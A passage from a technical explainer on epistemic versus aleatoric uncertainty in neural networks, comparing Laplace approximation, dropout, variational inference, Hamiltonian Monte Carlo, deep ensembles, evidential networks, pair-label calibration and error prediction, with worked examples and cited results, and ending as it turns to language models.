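Laplace's method needs only one trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the fitted weights, uses that curvature to set the width of a bell curve centred on them, and draws new weights from the bell curve. The full curvature matrix is too large for a big network, so programmers simplify it, for example by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

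Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, but normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off during prediction, so repeated passes give slightly different predictions for the same case. It needs only one training run but many passes per prediction. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 128 passes for each small photograph.

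Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths to bring the result as close as possible to the posterior. This takes one training run with about twice as many numbers to fit. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simple distribution from the posterior, which becomes very large if the simple distribution covers weights that the data rule out. In the earlier example of an instrument that measures the square of a quantity, 2 and −2 fit the readings equally well. A bell curve that matches the peak at 2 has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, although it gives almost no probability to −2. A bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 2 spans both peaks, but its divergence is about 1,600 nats because most of the values it covers fit badly. Minimising the divergence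 therefore fits the curve to one peak and leaves out the other.

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution converges to the posterior. It needs only the prior times the likelihood, so it avoids computing the normalizing integral. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one version of this method, treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Each small step requires a pass through all the training data.

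In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran this sampler on networks of practical size. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs, they ran three chains of 290 draws each, with 70,248 steps per draw, or about 61 million passes through the data in total. Ovadia and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same photographs with 200 passes, so the sampler used as many passes as about 300,000 such runs. Izmailov and colleagues presented the sampler as a research tool and did not recommend it for everyday use.

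A developer builds a deep ensemble by training M networks in full. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the same data in a different order. The developer then averages their predictions with equal weights.

| Method | What it keeps of the near-optimal set | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's method | A bell curve around one solution | One run plus a curvature calculation |
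| Dropout | Variants of one solution | One run |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, usually around one solution | One run with about twice as many numbers to fit |
| Deep ensemble | M separate solutions | M runs |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Draws from the posterior, if the chains run long enough | About 300,000 runs in Izmailov and colleagues' main experiment |

Suppose half the posterior lies in a region where every network gives a certain patient a 90% chance of disease, and the other half in a distant region where every network gives 10%. Laplace's method, started from a network in the 90% region, predicts 90% with almost no disagreement among networks. An ensemble split evenly between the regions predicts 50%, with a mutual-information term of 0.368 nats.

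A small ensemble may still miss a region. If each training run is equally likely to end in either of two regions, all five networks in an ensemble will end in the same one with probability 1/16. If only one run in ten reaches a particular region, an ensemble of five misses it 59% of the time, and an ensemble of ten 35%.

### The case for separate solutions

Many researchers, including those who introduced deep ensembles in 2017, classed them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that deep ensembles perform Bayesian averaging, often better than the methods called Bayesian.

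Wilson and Izmailov observe that ordinary training already approximates the posterior, very crudely, with a single point mass at the fitted weights. Any additional point masses should go where they most improve the averaged prediction, which need not be where a random draw from the posterior would fall. A second set of weights that computes nearly the same function as the first adds almost nothing to the average, however probable it is. Wilson and Izmailov expect predictions to vary little within one basin (a region of low loss around a solution) and much more between basins, so each additional training run should contribute more than another draw from around the same solution.

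Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that averaging several networks is different in kind from Bayesian averaging. Some ensembles combine models to build a richer predictor than any single member, and keep combining them however much data arrives. A Bayesian average assumes that one hypothesis is right and spreads its weight only while the data leave doubt about which. Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles behave like the Bayesian average here, because all the members have the same architecture and should converge on the same function as the data accumulate. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) explicitly assumes that the ensemble replaces the posterior with an equal-weight average of spikes at several of the posterior's local peaks.

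Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a small regression problem for which 200 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains gave a nearly exact posterior predictive distribution. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that distribution, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where variational inference was far too confident. The ensemble's predictions approached it quickly as the number of networks grew. Drawing more samples from the variational posterior hardly improved its predictions, because the samples all came from the same basin.

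Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, had already measured how much networks from one basin differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and made variants of each solution by using dropout, moving in random directions, and sampling from two kinds of Gaussian distribution. They then compared these variants with networks from separate runs. Less accurate networks can disagree more just because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues compared disagreement at similar levels of accuracy. Separate runs gave the better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

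Another test used photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes in CIFAR-10. Good models have no common reason to pick any particular class for such a picture, so a method that keeps their variety should show a lot of disagreement. Fort and colleagues measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for equally weighted models matches the mutual-information term up to a constant factor:

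| Source of the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve that includes the main correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Independent bell curve for each weight | 0.034 |

Networks drawn from the independent bell curves, the usual choice in variational inference, disagreed with each other less than a tenth as much as separately trained networks did. But separately trained networks also share mistakes. Two networks that are each right about 90% of images in a ten-class problem would disagree on about 19% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagreed less than this.

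Researchers have tried to get several solutions with less computation. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes methods that repeatedly raise the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to push one network out of its basin, then lower it and save a copy once the network settles. Fort and colleagues tested such a sampler and found that its networks varied significantly less than those from separate runs, probably because they shared a starting point. Wilson and Izmailov instead proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a bell curve around each member of an ensemble and draws 20 networks from each curve. MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than an ordinary ensemble but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. It did clearly better than a plain ensemble on heavily blurred images.

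### Ensembles on changed data, and larger single networks

The broadest evidence for ensembles at the time came from Ovadia and colleagues. They compared ensembles of ten networks with dropout, variational inference and several other methods on images, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertising records. They then changed the test data step by step, for instance by applying 16 kinds of distortion to photographs at five intensities.

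Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the data changed, but ensembles held up best on most tasks. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries. Correcting a single network's probabilities using held-back data from the original source worked well on unchanged data but failed as the changes grew. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of one with 50.

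An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one of its members, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by training single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer), which did no better than the standard ones under medium or large changes. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, so the ensemble still had an advantage in size.

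Abe, Buchanan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They found that larger single networks of similar accuracy could match ensembles in both the quality of their uncertainty estimates and their performance on changed data. An ensemble's performance on changed data depended mainly on its performance on the original data. The diversity of its members did not meaningfully improve its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

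This weakens one argument for ensembles, because good benchmark scores don't show that the members' disagreement was useful. Averaging may just have improved the predictions, as using a larger network can. Osband and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their plain ensemble was hardly better than one network at predicting ten labels jointly. But even if a larger network matches an ensemble's probabilities, we still can't tell from its prediction of 50% whether it reflects noise or conflicting models.

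### How close do ensembles come to the posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues used their compute-intensive sampler to compare ensembles with something near the true posterior on realistic tasks. Averaging over the posterior gave better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also beat an ensemble at classifying film reviews. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the sampler's than those of standard variational inference, and about as close as those of a popular sampler that needs less compute. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's ranking of the methods. Izmailov and colleagues still describe the ensemble's predictive distributions as distinct from the sampler's, so the ensemble only approximates averaging over the posterior.

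Their results suggest that good solutions may not lie in isolated basins. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and 98% on the film reviews, pooling several chains added little to the spread found within single chains. If the basins were isolated, a single chain would stay in one and miss the variety in the others. For some photographs, one chain moved between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. The posterior therefore seems to contain connected regions with very different predictions. The methods that fit a bell curve around one solution may be missing variety within that region because the curve has the wrong shape.

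A faithful posterior did not always predict better. When Izmailov and colleagues distorted the test photographs, the sampler's average did worse than the ensemble, and when the distortion was strong it also did worse than a single ordinary network. A posterior describes the uncertainty that remains if the prior, the hypothesis space and the source of the data are as assumed, and distorted photographs violate the last assumption.

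Another challenge to exact posteriors comes from "tempering", which sharpens or flattens the posterior by raising it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a lower T makes it narrower, or "colder". For the coin that landed heads 5 times in 10 tosses, with a uniform prior, T = 1/4 gives the same posterior as 20 heads in 40 tosses, and the standard deviation falls from 0.139 to 0.076. Lowering T discards epistemic uncertainty that the assumptions imply. Wenzel and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2020 that cold posteriors predicted better than the ordinary posterior, which did worse than a single trained network in their experiments.

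Izmailov and colleagues trace most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared, and on the film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. They suggest that augmentation effectively supplies more data than the likelihood accounts for, so a narrower posterior may be appropriate. Cold posteriors still helped on noisy test images. The exact posterior therefore seems adequate when its assumptions hold, but a developer who augments the data or expects inputs unlike the training data cannot assume it will do better than a cold one.

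### Do random seeds sample the posterior?

Even if an ensemble reaches several good solutions, weighting them equally is right only if training reaches each kind of solution roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They estimated how often training produced each function, identified by its labels on a test set, and how probable that function would be among randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated strongly across a range of networks and datasets, although smaller differences depended on the training settings. On this evidence, separate runs are roughly draws from a posterior.

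Young argues that disagreement in an ensemble reflects the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. He proves this for two situations with quite different mechanisms.

In linear regression with more weights than examples, no noise and no penalty on large weights, the variance of an ensemble's predictions can depend on the models' starting weights as well as on the data. Suppose each model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, which has no effect on the error for that example. For a new case with inputs (1, 1), each model predicts 3 plus its starting value of w₂. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 if they have a standard deviation of 1.

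In general, let Px be the part of a new input x that lies outside all the directions covered by the training inputs, let α be the standard deviation of the starting weights, and let τ be that of the prior. Then

ensemble variance = α²‖Px‖², posterior variance = τ²‖Px‖².

The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and training more networks doesn't correct this. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models. For starting scales from about 0.03 to 10, the formula's median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble matched the correct variance only where α equalled τ.

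This result is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' finding. Their posterior came from conditioning randomly drawn weights on the data, so its prior resembles the starting distribution. In Young's linear problem, an ensemble with α = τ is an exact sample from the posterior. That posterior may not express anybody's reasonable beliefs about the problem, however. Developers choose the scale of the starting weights to make training work, which doesn't ensure that the scale suits a problem about patients or photographs. A penalty on large weights, which Young's theorem excludes, would cause a different error in the example. It would pull w₂ toward zero in every model, so the models would agree about the new case without any evidence about w₂.

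In Young's other situation, the networks agree completely but the uncertainty remains. He returns to the two-region example with 10% label noise, where records from region 0 never reveal the hidden bit J and the mutual-information term stays at 0.3681 nats. Each network now takes a whole dataset of 12 coin-flip labels from region 0 as input and predicts a label in region 1. Instead of learning from one dataset, it trains on a long series of new problems, each with its own value of J.

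Half of these problems have J = 0 and half have J = 1, and the input never shows which. A 50/50 prediction has the lowest average log loss and is also the correct posterior predictive, so every well-trained network converges to it, whatever its starting weights. In ensembles of eight small networks, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the correct value stayed at 0.3681 nats. An ensemble that sampled the posterior over J would have the correct disagreement, because four of its networks would predict 10% and four would predict 90%.

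The proof assumes that the networks can represent the exact posterior predictive, that no other prediction does as well on average, and that training converges to it. These assumptions suit networks trained across many tasks, like the earlier network that read records of coin tosses. They do not describe a deep ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, where J has a single value and none of the training labels come from region 1. Young presents his two situations as extremes with ordinary practice in between, and does not measure the size of the error for an ordinary ensemble of image classifiers.

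One label from region 1 would remove most of the uncertainty about J, so a user who reads 0.00035 nats as "nothing more to learn" would make a serious mistake. The ensemble's agreement could also be defended, if the predictor is the whole rule for turning a dataset into a prediction. The best such rule predicts 50/50, and every network has learned it, so no doubt remains about which rule is right. The uncertainty about J is inside that prediction, where disagreement between networks cannot show it.

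In Jiménez and colleagues' simulations, a deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Those simulations and the results above make the size of an ensemble's disagreement hard to interpret, because it partly depends on starting weights, penalties and training length.

### Rescaling an ensemble's disagreement

If the size of the disagreement is arbitrary, a developer can try to correct it with labelled data the networks have not seen. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the averaged prediction's logits by one constant. (For a yes/no outcome, a logit is the logarithm of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)].) A single constant makes all predictions more confident or all less confident, so it can't correct an ensemble that exaggerates noise where data are plentiful and understates the disagreement between models where data are scarce.

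Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. If f_m is the logit from network m and f̄ is the average logit, the corrected logit is

[f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁.

The constant c₁ makes every network more or less confident, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between networks, which adjusts the epistemic part. The program converts the corrected logits back to probabilities and averages them. It tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on the held-back data. The program uses only the networks' output probabilities and doesn't retrain the networks.

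For example, suppose two networks both give one patient a 90% chance of disease, but give a second patient 80% and 95%. The averages are 90% and 87.5%. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, the average rises to 94% for the first patient, where the networks agree, and falls to 72% for the second, where they disagree. No single temperature could do this, because it would move both averages toward 50% or both away from it.

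Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text-classification tasks, with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. They report reductions of up to 15% in log loss and up to 20% in the size of prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to include the right one at a chosen rate. On some tasks, five corrected networks did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50, with about a tenth of the computation for prediction. These are the best cases from a version the researchers call preliminary, so typical gains may be smaller.

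A constant like c₂ would correct the ensemble's disagreement in Young's linear problem, where it is wrong by the same factor, τ/α, for every input. JUCAL handles only classification, but Heiss and colleagues cite work that applies the same idea to regression. A constant cannot restore disagreement that has vanished, because multiplying a difference of zero by any constant leaves zero. The held-back data also have to contain cases like the ones in question. In the two-region example, labels from region 0 would not show how far to stretch the networks' differences in region 1.

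## Can a single network report what it does not know?

An ensemble needs several training runs and several predictions per case. A single network that outputs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty with each prediction would take less computation. But training data usually contain one label per input, which may not show whether a prediction of 50% reflects noise or epistemic uncertainty.

### Why one label per input is not enough

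*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-ray scans to explain the difficulty. Suppose that for every scan in a large group, a network predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one. Or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, but the network can't tell the two halves apart. Since no scan appears twice, the data don't show whether doctors would disagree about any particular scan.

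| | Every scan is ambiguous | Every scan is clear, but the network can't tell which kind it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans labelled "cast" | 50% | 50% |
| Log loss of the 50% prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Log loss of the Bayes predictor | 0.693 | 0 |
| How often two doctors agree on a scan | Half the time | Always |

With one label per scan, a developer can measure only the share of "cast" labels and the network's own loss. Both are the same in the two cases, and the prediction is calibrated in each. Computing the Bayes predictor's loss would require the true probabilities, and measuring agreement would require a second label.

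Developers usually fill this gap with an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar probabilities, which lets them treat neighbouring cases like repeated tosses of one coin. The assumption fails for the clear scans, because scans that look alike to the network have opposite answers. A stronger network might separate them and lower the loss. But if several stronger networks do no better, the scans may be ambiguous, or the networks may all be missing the same detail. *Experts Don't Cheat* cites a proof that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, one label per input is not enough in general to show how close a model is to them.

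### Networks that output a second-order distribution

Evidential learning tries to get the missing information by changing what the network outputs. For a yes/no outcome, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, instead of one probability. They define a beta distribution over the probability of "yes", with mean a/(a + b). The distribution is flat when both numbers are 1 and has a narrow peak at 0.5 when both are 500. A user would read the flat distribution as ignorance of the probability and the narrow peak as noise in the outcome. For more than two classes, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead.

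Training such a network requires a loss that compares a distribution over probabilities with a single label. One common choice is the expected loss of a probability drawn at random from the distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that minimising this loss does not make the network represent its uncertainty faithfully. Log loss and squared error are convex in the predicted probability, so moving all the distribution's weight to its average never raises the expected loss and usually lowers it.

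For the coin that landed heads 5 times in 10, the posterior under a uniform prior has an expected log loss of 0.737 nats per toss on those ten tosses, while a spike at 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Training would therefore favour the spike after 10 tosses, just as it would after 1,000.

Developers therefore add a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from a flat distribution. This resembles Bayesian inference, because a posterior also minimises a sum of expected loss and divergence from the prior. But Bayes' rule counts the prior once for the whole dataset, whereas this training method applies the penalty to every example. For a coin with a share p̂ of heads and log loss, the best output is a beta distribution with

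a = 1 + p̂/λ and b = 1 + (1 − p̂)/λ.

The number of tosses does not appear. The output has the width of a posterior after 1/λ tosses, however many there really were. These are the standard deviations for the two coins:

| | 5 heads in 10 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Output with λ = 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Output with λ = 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Output with λ = 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
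| Output with no penalty | 0 | 0 |

A developer could get both coins right by setting λ to one over the number of tosses, but the network's output would then only reflect a number the developer had supplied. With real inputs, the relevant number is how many training cases resemble the new one. No single λ is right, because that number varies from input to input.

Bengs and colleagues state the requirements more generally. The expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, it should fall at some point, and the output should concentrate on the true probability. They prove that a large enough λ prevents this convergence, and they argue that a very small λ brings back the false certainty.

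Their simulations do not fully match their conclusion that uncertainty fails to fall with more data. For a fair coin with λ = 10, the entropy of the output distribution fell from 8.19 bits with 1,000 tosses to 4.87 with 100,000, which means the distribution became about one tenth as wide. A correct posterior would narrow by the same factor. These figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole dataset rather than once per toss. The simulations do support the complaint that the amount of uncertainty is arbitrary, because with 1,000 tosses, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 made the distribution ten times as wide.

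The proofs cover only the losses proposed by then, and Bengs and colleagues left open whether a better one exists. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) addresses this question by defining when a second-order loss is "proper". An ordinary loss, such as log loss, is proper if predicting the true distribution minimises it on average. A second-order loss is proper if predicting the distribution that the true probabilities themselves follow minimises it on average.

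The X-ray example suggests why a loss that scores one label at a time cannot reward the right answer. The average loss over the group depends only on how often each label occurs, and "cast" occurs half the time in both cases. Any output that minimises the average for ambiguous scans also minimises it for clear ones.

The good results reported for evidential networks support using their uncertainty scores to rank cases, but not to decide how much remains to be learned. Bengs and colleagues accept that most published studies report good results, though they find the reasons unclear. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports good detection of unfamiliar inputs with a related design, a network that can give weight to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. But detection requires only that uncertainty be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a network can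 pass this test even if all its estimates are ten times too small.

### Predicting pairs of answers

A second label for each scan resolves the X-ray example, because two independent doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

*Experts Don't Cheat* turns this into a training method. The network learns to predict the first answer from the input, and then the second answer from the input and the first. Someone who knows the true probabilities would learn nothing about the second answer from the first. If adding the first answer to the input changes the network's prediction of the second, the network was missing something about the original input. The title refers to a student copying a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

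After training, nobody needs to supply a real first answer. A user reads off the probability of an answer y, enters y as if somebody had given it, and reads off the probability of y again. If the network is calibrated on pairs, the variance of the true probability around the prediction is

p(y) × [p(y again, given y) − p(y)].

Take three networks that all give "cast" a probability of 50%:

| True probabilities in the group | Prediction after one "cast" answer | Epistemic variance |
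|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

For the group with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two doctors both answer "cast" with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that the first doctor answers "cast", gives a probability of 0.82 that the second doctor agrees. The formula then gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals the variance between two models that predict 0.9 and 0.1, but it comes from one network.

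The variance also limits how far off most predictions can be. For a calibrated network, at least 95% of cases with variance v have a true probability within √(v/0.05) of the prediction. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction in at least 95% of cases.

Calibration on pairs is hard to achieve when data are scarce. A network that has seen ten pairs of labels for some kind of scan may have learned the wrong rate and still not change its prediction after seeing a first answer. Held-back pairs can reveal such errors on average. If the prediction is p̂ and the true probability is p, the squared error on one label, (y − p̂)², averages p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)², which mixes noise with error. The product of the errors on two independent labels, (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂), averages exactly (p − p̂)², because the noise in one label is unrelated to the noise in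 the other. For p = 0.9 and p̂ = 0.5, the averages are 0.25 and 0.16. *Experts Don't Cheat* uses such products to widen a network's stated intervals until they are reliable for random new cases from the same source.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which provides at least 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The share of people who chose each label served as the true probability. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table compares the epistemic variance that each method reported with its actual squared error, both added up over the classes:

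| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change. The pair predictors' estimates rose with the error. All the methods used the same labels, although the ensemble and the evidential network treated the two labels of a pair as separate examples. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results don't show how the estimates would behave on unfamiliar data.

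Under this method, what counts as ignorance depends on what the two answers have in common. In another experiment, a network learned from demonstrations to find a path across a grid containing a frozen lake, with one unsafe patch of ice placed at random each time. The demonstrators always knew where the patch was, but the network's input showed it only half the time. The patch was in the same place for both demonstrations in a pair, so when it was hidden, one path across the lake made the same path more likely the second time. The researchers rejected paths whose probability changed too much in this way, which left only routes around the lake.

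Given only the network's inputs, the position of the hidden patch of ice is noise, because no number of further demonstrations would reveal it. With paired demonstrations, it counts as ignorance, because the patch stays in the same place when the second demonstrator chooses a path. This classification is more useful for avoiding the ice.

### Calibration on several labels

Two labels per scan determine the variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not their whole distribution. Suppose 32% of the scans in a group have a probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, as in the group where half the scans have 0.9 and half have 0.1, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both groups. But the average entropy is 0.250 nats in the first group and 0.325 in the second. Three labels per scan would not distinguish the groups either, but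 four would, because all four doctors would agree on 68.5% of the scans in the first group and 65.6% in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues define a complete report as one that is "higher-order calibrated". The network outputs a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities, and the true probabilities of all the inputs that receive this output must follow it. Ordinary calibration requires only the averages to match. Under the stronger condition, the average entropy of the output equals the average true noise in the group, and the mutual-information term measures how much the true probabilities in the group differ. The proof makes no assumption about the source of the data.

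A developer can obtain an approximation from any trained classifier by grouping held-back inputs that receive similar predictions, collecting k labels for each input, and recording the fraction of its labels in each class. The list of these fractions becomes the second-order output for the whole group. If five scans in a group have two labels each, and their "cast" fractions are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the output puts 40% of its weight on 0 and 60% on 1.

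For a yes/no outcome, having only k labels per input adds an error of at most 1/√k, measured by how far probability would have to be moved to correct the distribution. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 this way takes 100 labels per input. Ahdritz and colleagues show that far fewer labels are enough to estimate the noise alone, and that two per input suffice if noise is measured by variance. The number of inputs required grows in proportion to k for yes/no outcomes, but with more classes it can grow as fast as the number of classes raised to the power k.

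They also tested their method on CIFAR-10H, using half the images for calibration and half for testing. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, but people recognised them easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous, although they included one clear picture of a cat in somebody's arms, on which the labellers had also disagreed.

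The guarantee is about averages over a group, so a network that treats very different inputs alike can satisfy it while describing none of them well, though it will report high epistemic uncertainty for them. A harder limit is that many outcomes happen only once. After a patient recovers or doesn't, nobody can observe a second independent outcome for that patient. A second opinion is easier to get, but two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree on a scan, and their agreement shows only that doctors' opinions vary little.

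### Predicting the network's own error

DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, estimates the excess risk, which includes the model-class gap. It trains a second model to predict the first model's loss at each input and subtracts an estimate of the noise. For group B in the clinic, subtracting 0.24 from 0.33 gives an estimated excess risk of 0.09.

The second model has to learn from losses on cases that the first model has not yet trained on. When a system chooses new cases to label, each one provides such a loss before the first model is retrained. Retraining then usually shrinks the error on that case, so the recorded loss goes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model additional inputs, such as the density of the training data around the case and the first model's variance there.

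Error prediction helped in an example where a Gaussian process was fitted to data on both sides of a gap. The process's estimated uncertainty inside the gap was much too small, and after five more examples it fell to almost zero everywhere, so it would not have led a learner to explore the gap. An error predictor that learned how the estimated variance related to the actual errors gave more reasonable estimates.

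The estimated excess can only be as accurate as the noise estimate. If the clinic put the noise in group B at 0.30 instead of 0.24, the estimated excess would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. Without a noise estimate, the predicted loss gives only an upper limit on the excess. The limit is exact when outcomes have no noise, as in a deterministic simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that any proper loss divides into an irreducible part and a part due to imperfect knowledge, so switching to another proper loss does not remove the need to estimate the noise.

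*Experts Don't Cheat* describes how Lahlou and colleagues estimate noise from two outcomes for the same input. The model's bias cancels in the difference y₁ − y₂, and half the average of (y₁ − y₂)² is the noise variance. Estimates from single outcomes are much less reliable. In the earlier regression example, a network whose predictions were off by 0.3 estimated a noise variance of 0.10 when the true value was 0.01. Its total squared error was also 0.10, so subtracting the noise estimate would leave no excess error and completely hide the mistake in its predictions.

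### Networks that learn to average over hypotheses

Training on many related tasks is another way to get repeated outcomes, and the coin-reading network described earlier is a simple example. Its next-toss prediction is the posterior predictive, with the training coins as the prior, so one set of weights covers every heads probability in the collection of coins.

That prediction alone still hides the split, but the pair formula works here as well, with an imaginary toss in place of the first doctor's answer. For the coin with ten tosses, an imaginary head raises the prediction from 1/2 to 7/13, and the formula gives

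1/2 × (7/13 − 1/2) = 0.0192.

The square root is 0.139, exactly the standard deviation of the posterior. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, the same calculation gives 0.016. The method works because the training data contain many tosses of each coin, which show how much one toss should change the prediction for the next.

These figures are right only for coins like those in the training collection. The earlier prior for ordinary coins carries as much weight as 200 tosses. Under that prior, the standard deviation after 5 heads in 10 tosses is 0.034, but the network's output would still imply 0.139. To correct this, a developer would have to retrain the network on a more realistic collection of coins.

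The user must also be able to enter an imaginary outcome that carries information about what the network does not know. The networks in Young's hidden-bit experiment accepted only labels from region 0, which carry no information about the bit. If a network had also trained on records that included a label from region 1, an imaginary label of 1 from that region would raise its prediction from 50% to 82%, and the pair formula would give an epistemic variance of 0.16.

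## What do the two kinds of uncertainty mean for language models?

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The earlier definitions of both kinds of uncertainty still apply, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the outcome. Uncertainty about which of several right answers comes next is aleatoric, while uncertainty because the model never learned a fact is epistemic.

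Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two unfinished sentences about a lake. The first has essentially one right continuation and the second has many. Suppose a small model makes these predictions:

| Text so far | Predicted next token |
|---|---|
| Vänern is the largest lake in | "Sweden" 40%, "Norway" 30%, "Finland" 30% |
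| Vänern is | "a" 40%, "the" 30%, "located" 30% |

Both predictions have an entropy of 1.57 bits. A better-informed model would give "Sweden" nearly 100%, but would still divide its probability among several continuations of the second sentence. The token probabilities alone don't show which case applies. Ahdritz and colleagues compared two LLaMA models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles. The tokens that only the smaller model was uncertain about tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms.

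### What repeated sampling measures

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Changing the random seed for this sampling can change the answer but not the model, so repeated sampling measures the spread of one model's answers. A deep ensemble measures disagreement among several models that fit the training data, each trained with a different random seed.

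Suppose two models fit the training text equally well, but one always names Sweden and the other always names Norway. Ten samples from either model will all name the same country, although the mutual-information term for the pair is one bit. If both models instead give each country a 50% probability, samples from either one will vary, although their predictions are the same and the term is zero.

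The spread in one model's answers can still be a sign of missing knowledge. A single network can average over several hypotheses, as the coin-reading network did. If a question has only one right answer, that answer has no noise, so answers that differ in meaning point to something the model failed to learn. But a user often doesn't know how many right answers a question has.

### Grouping answers by meaning

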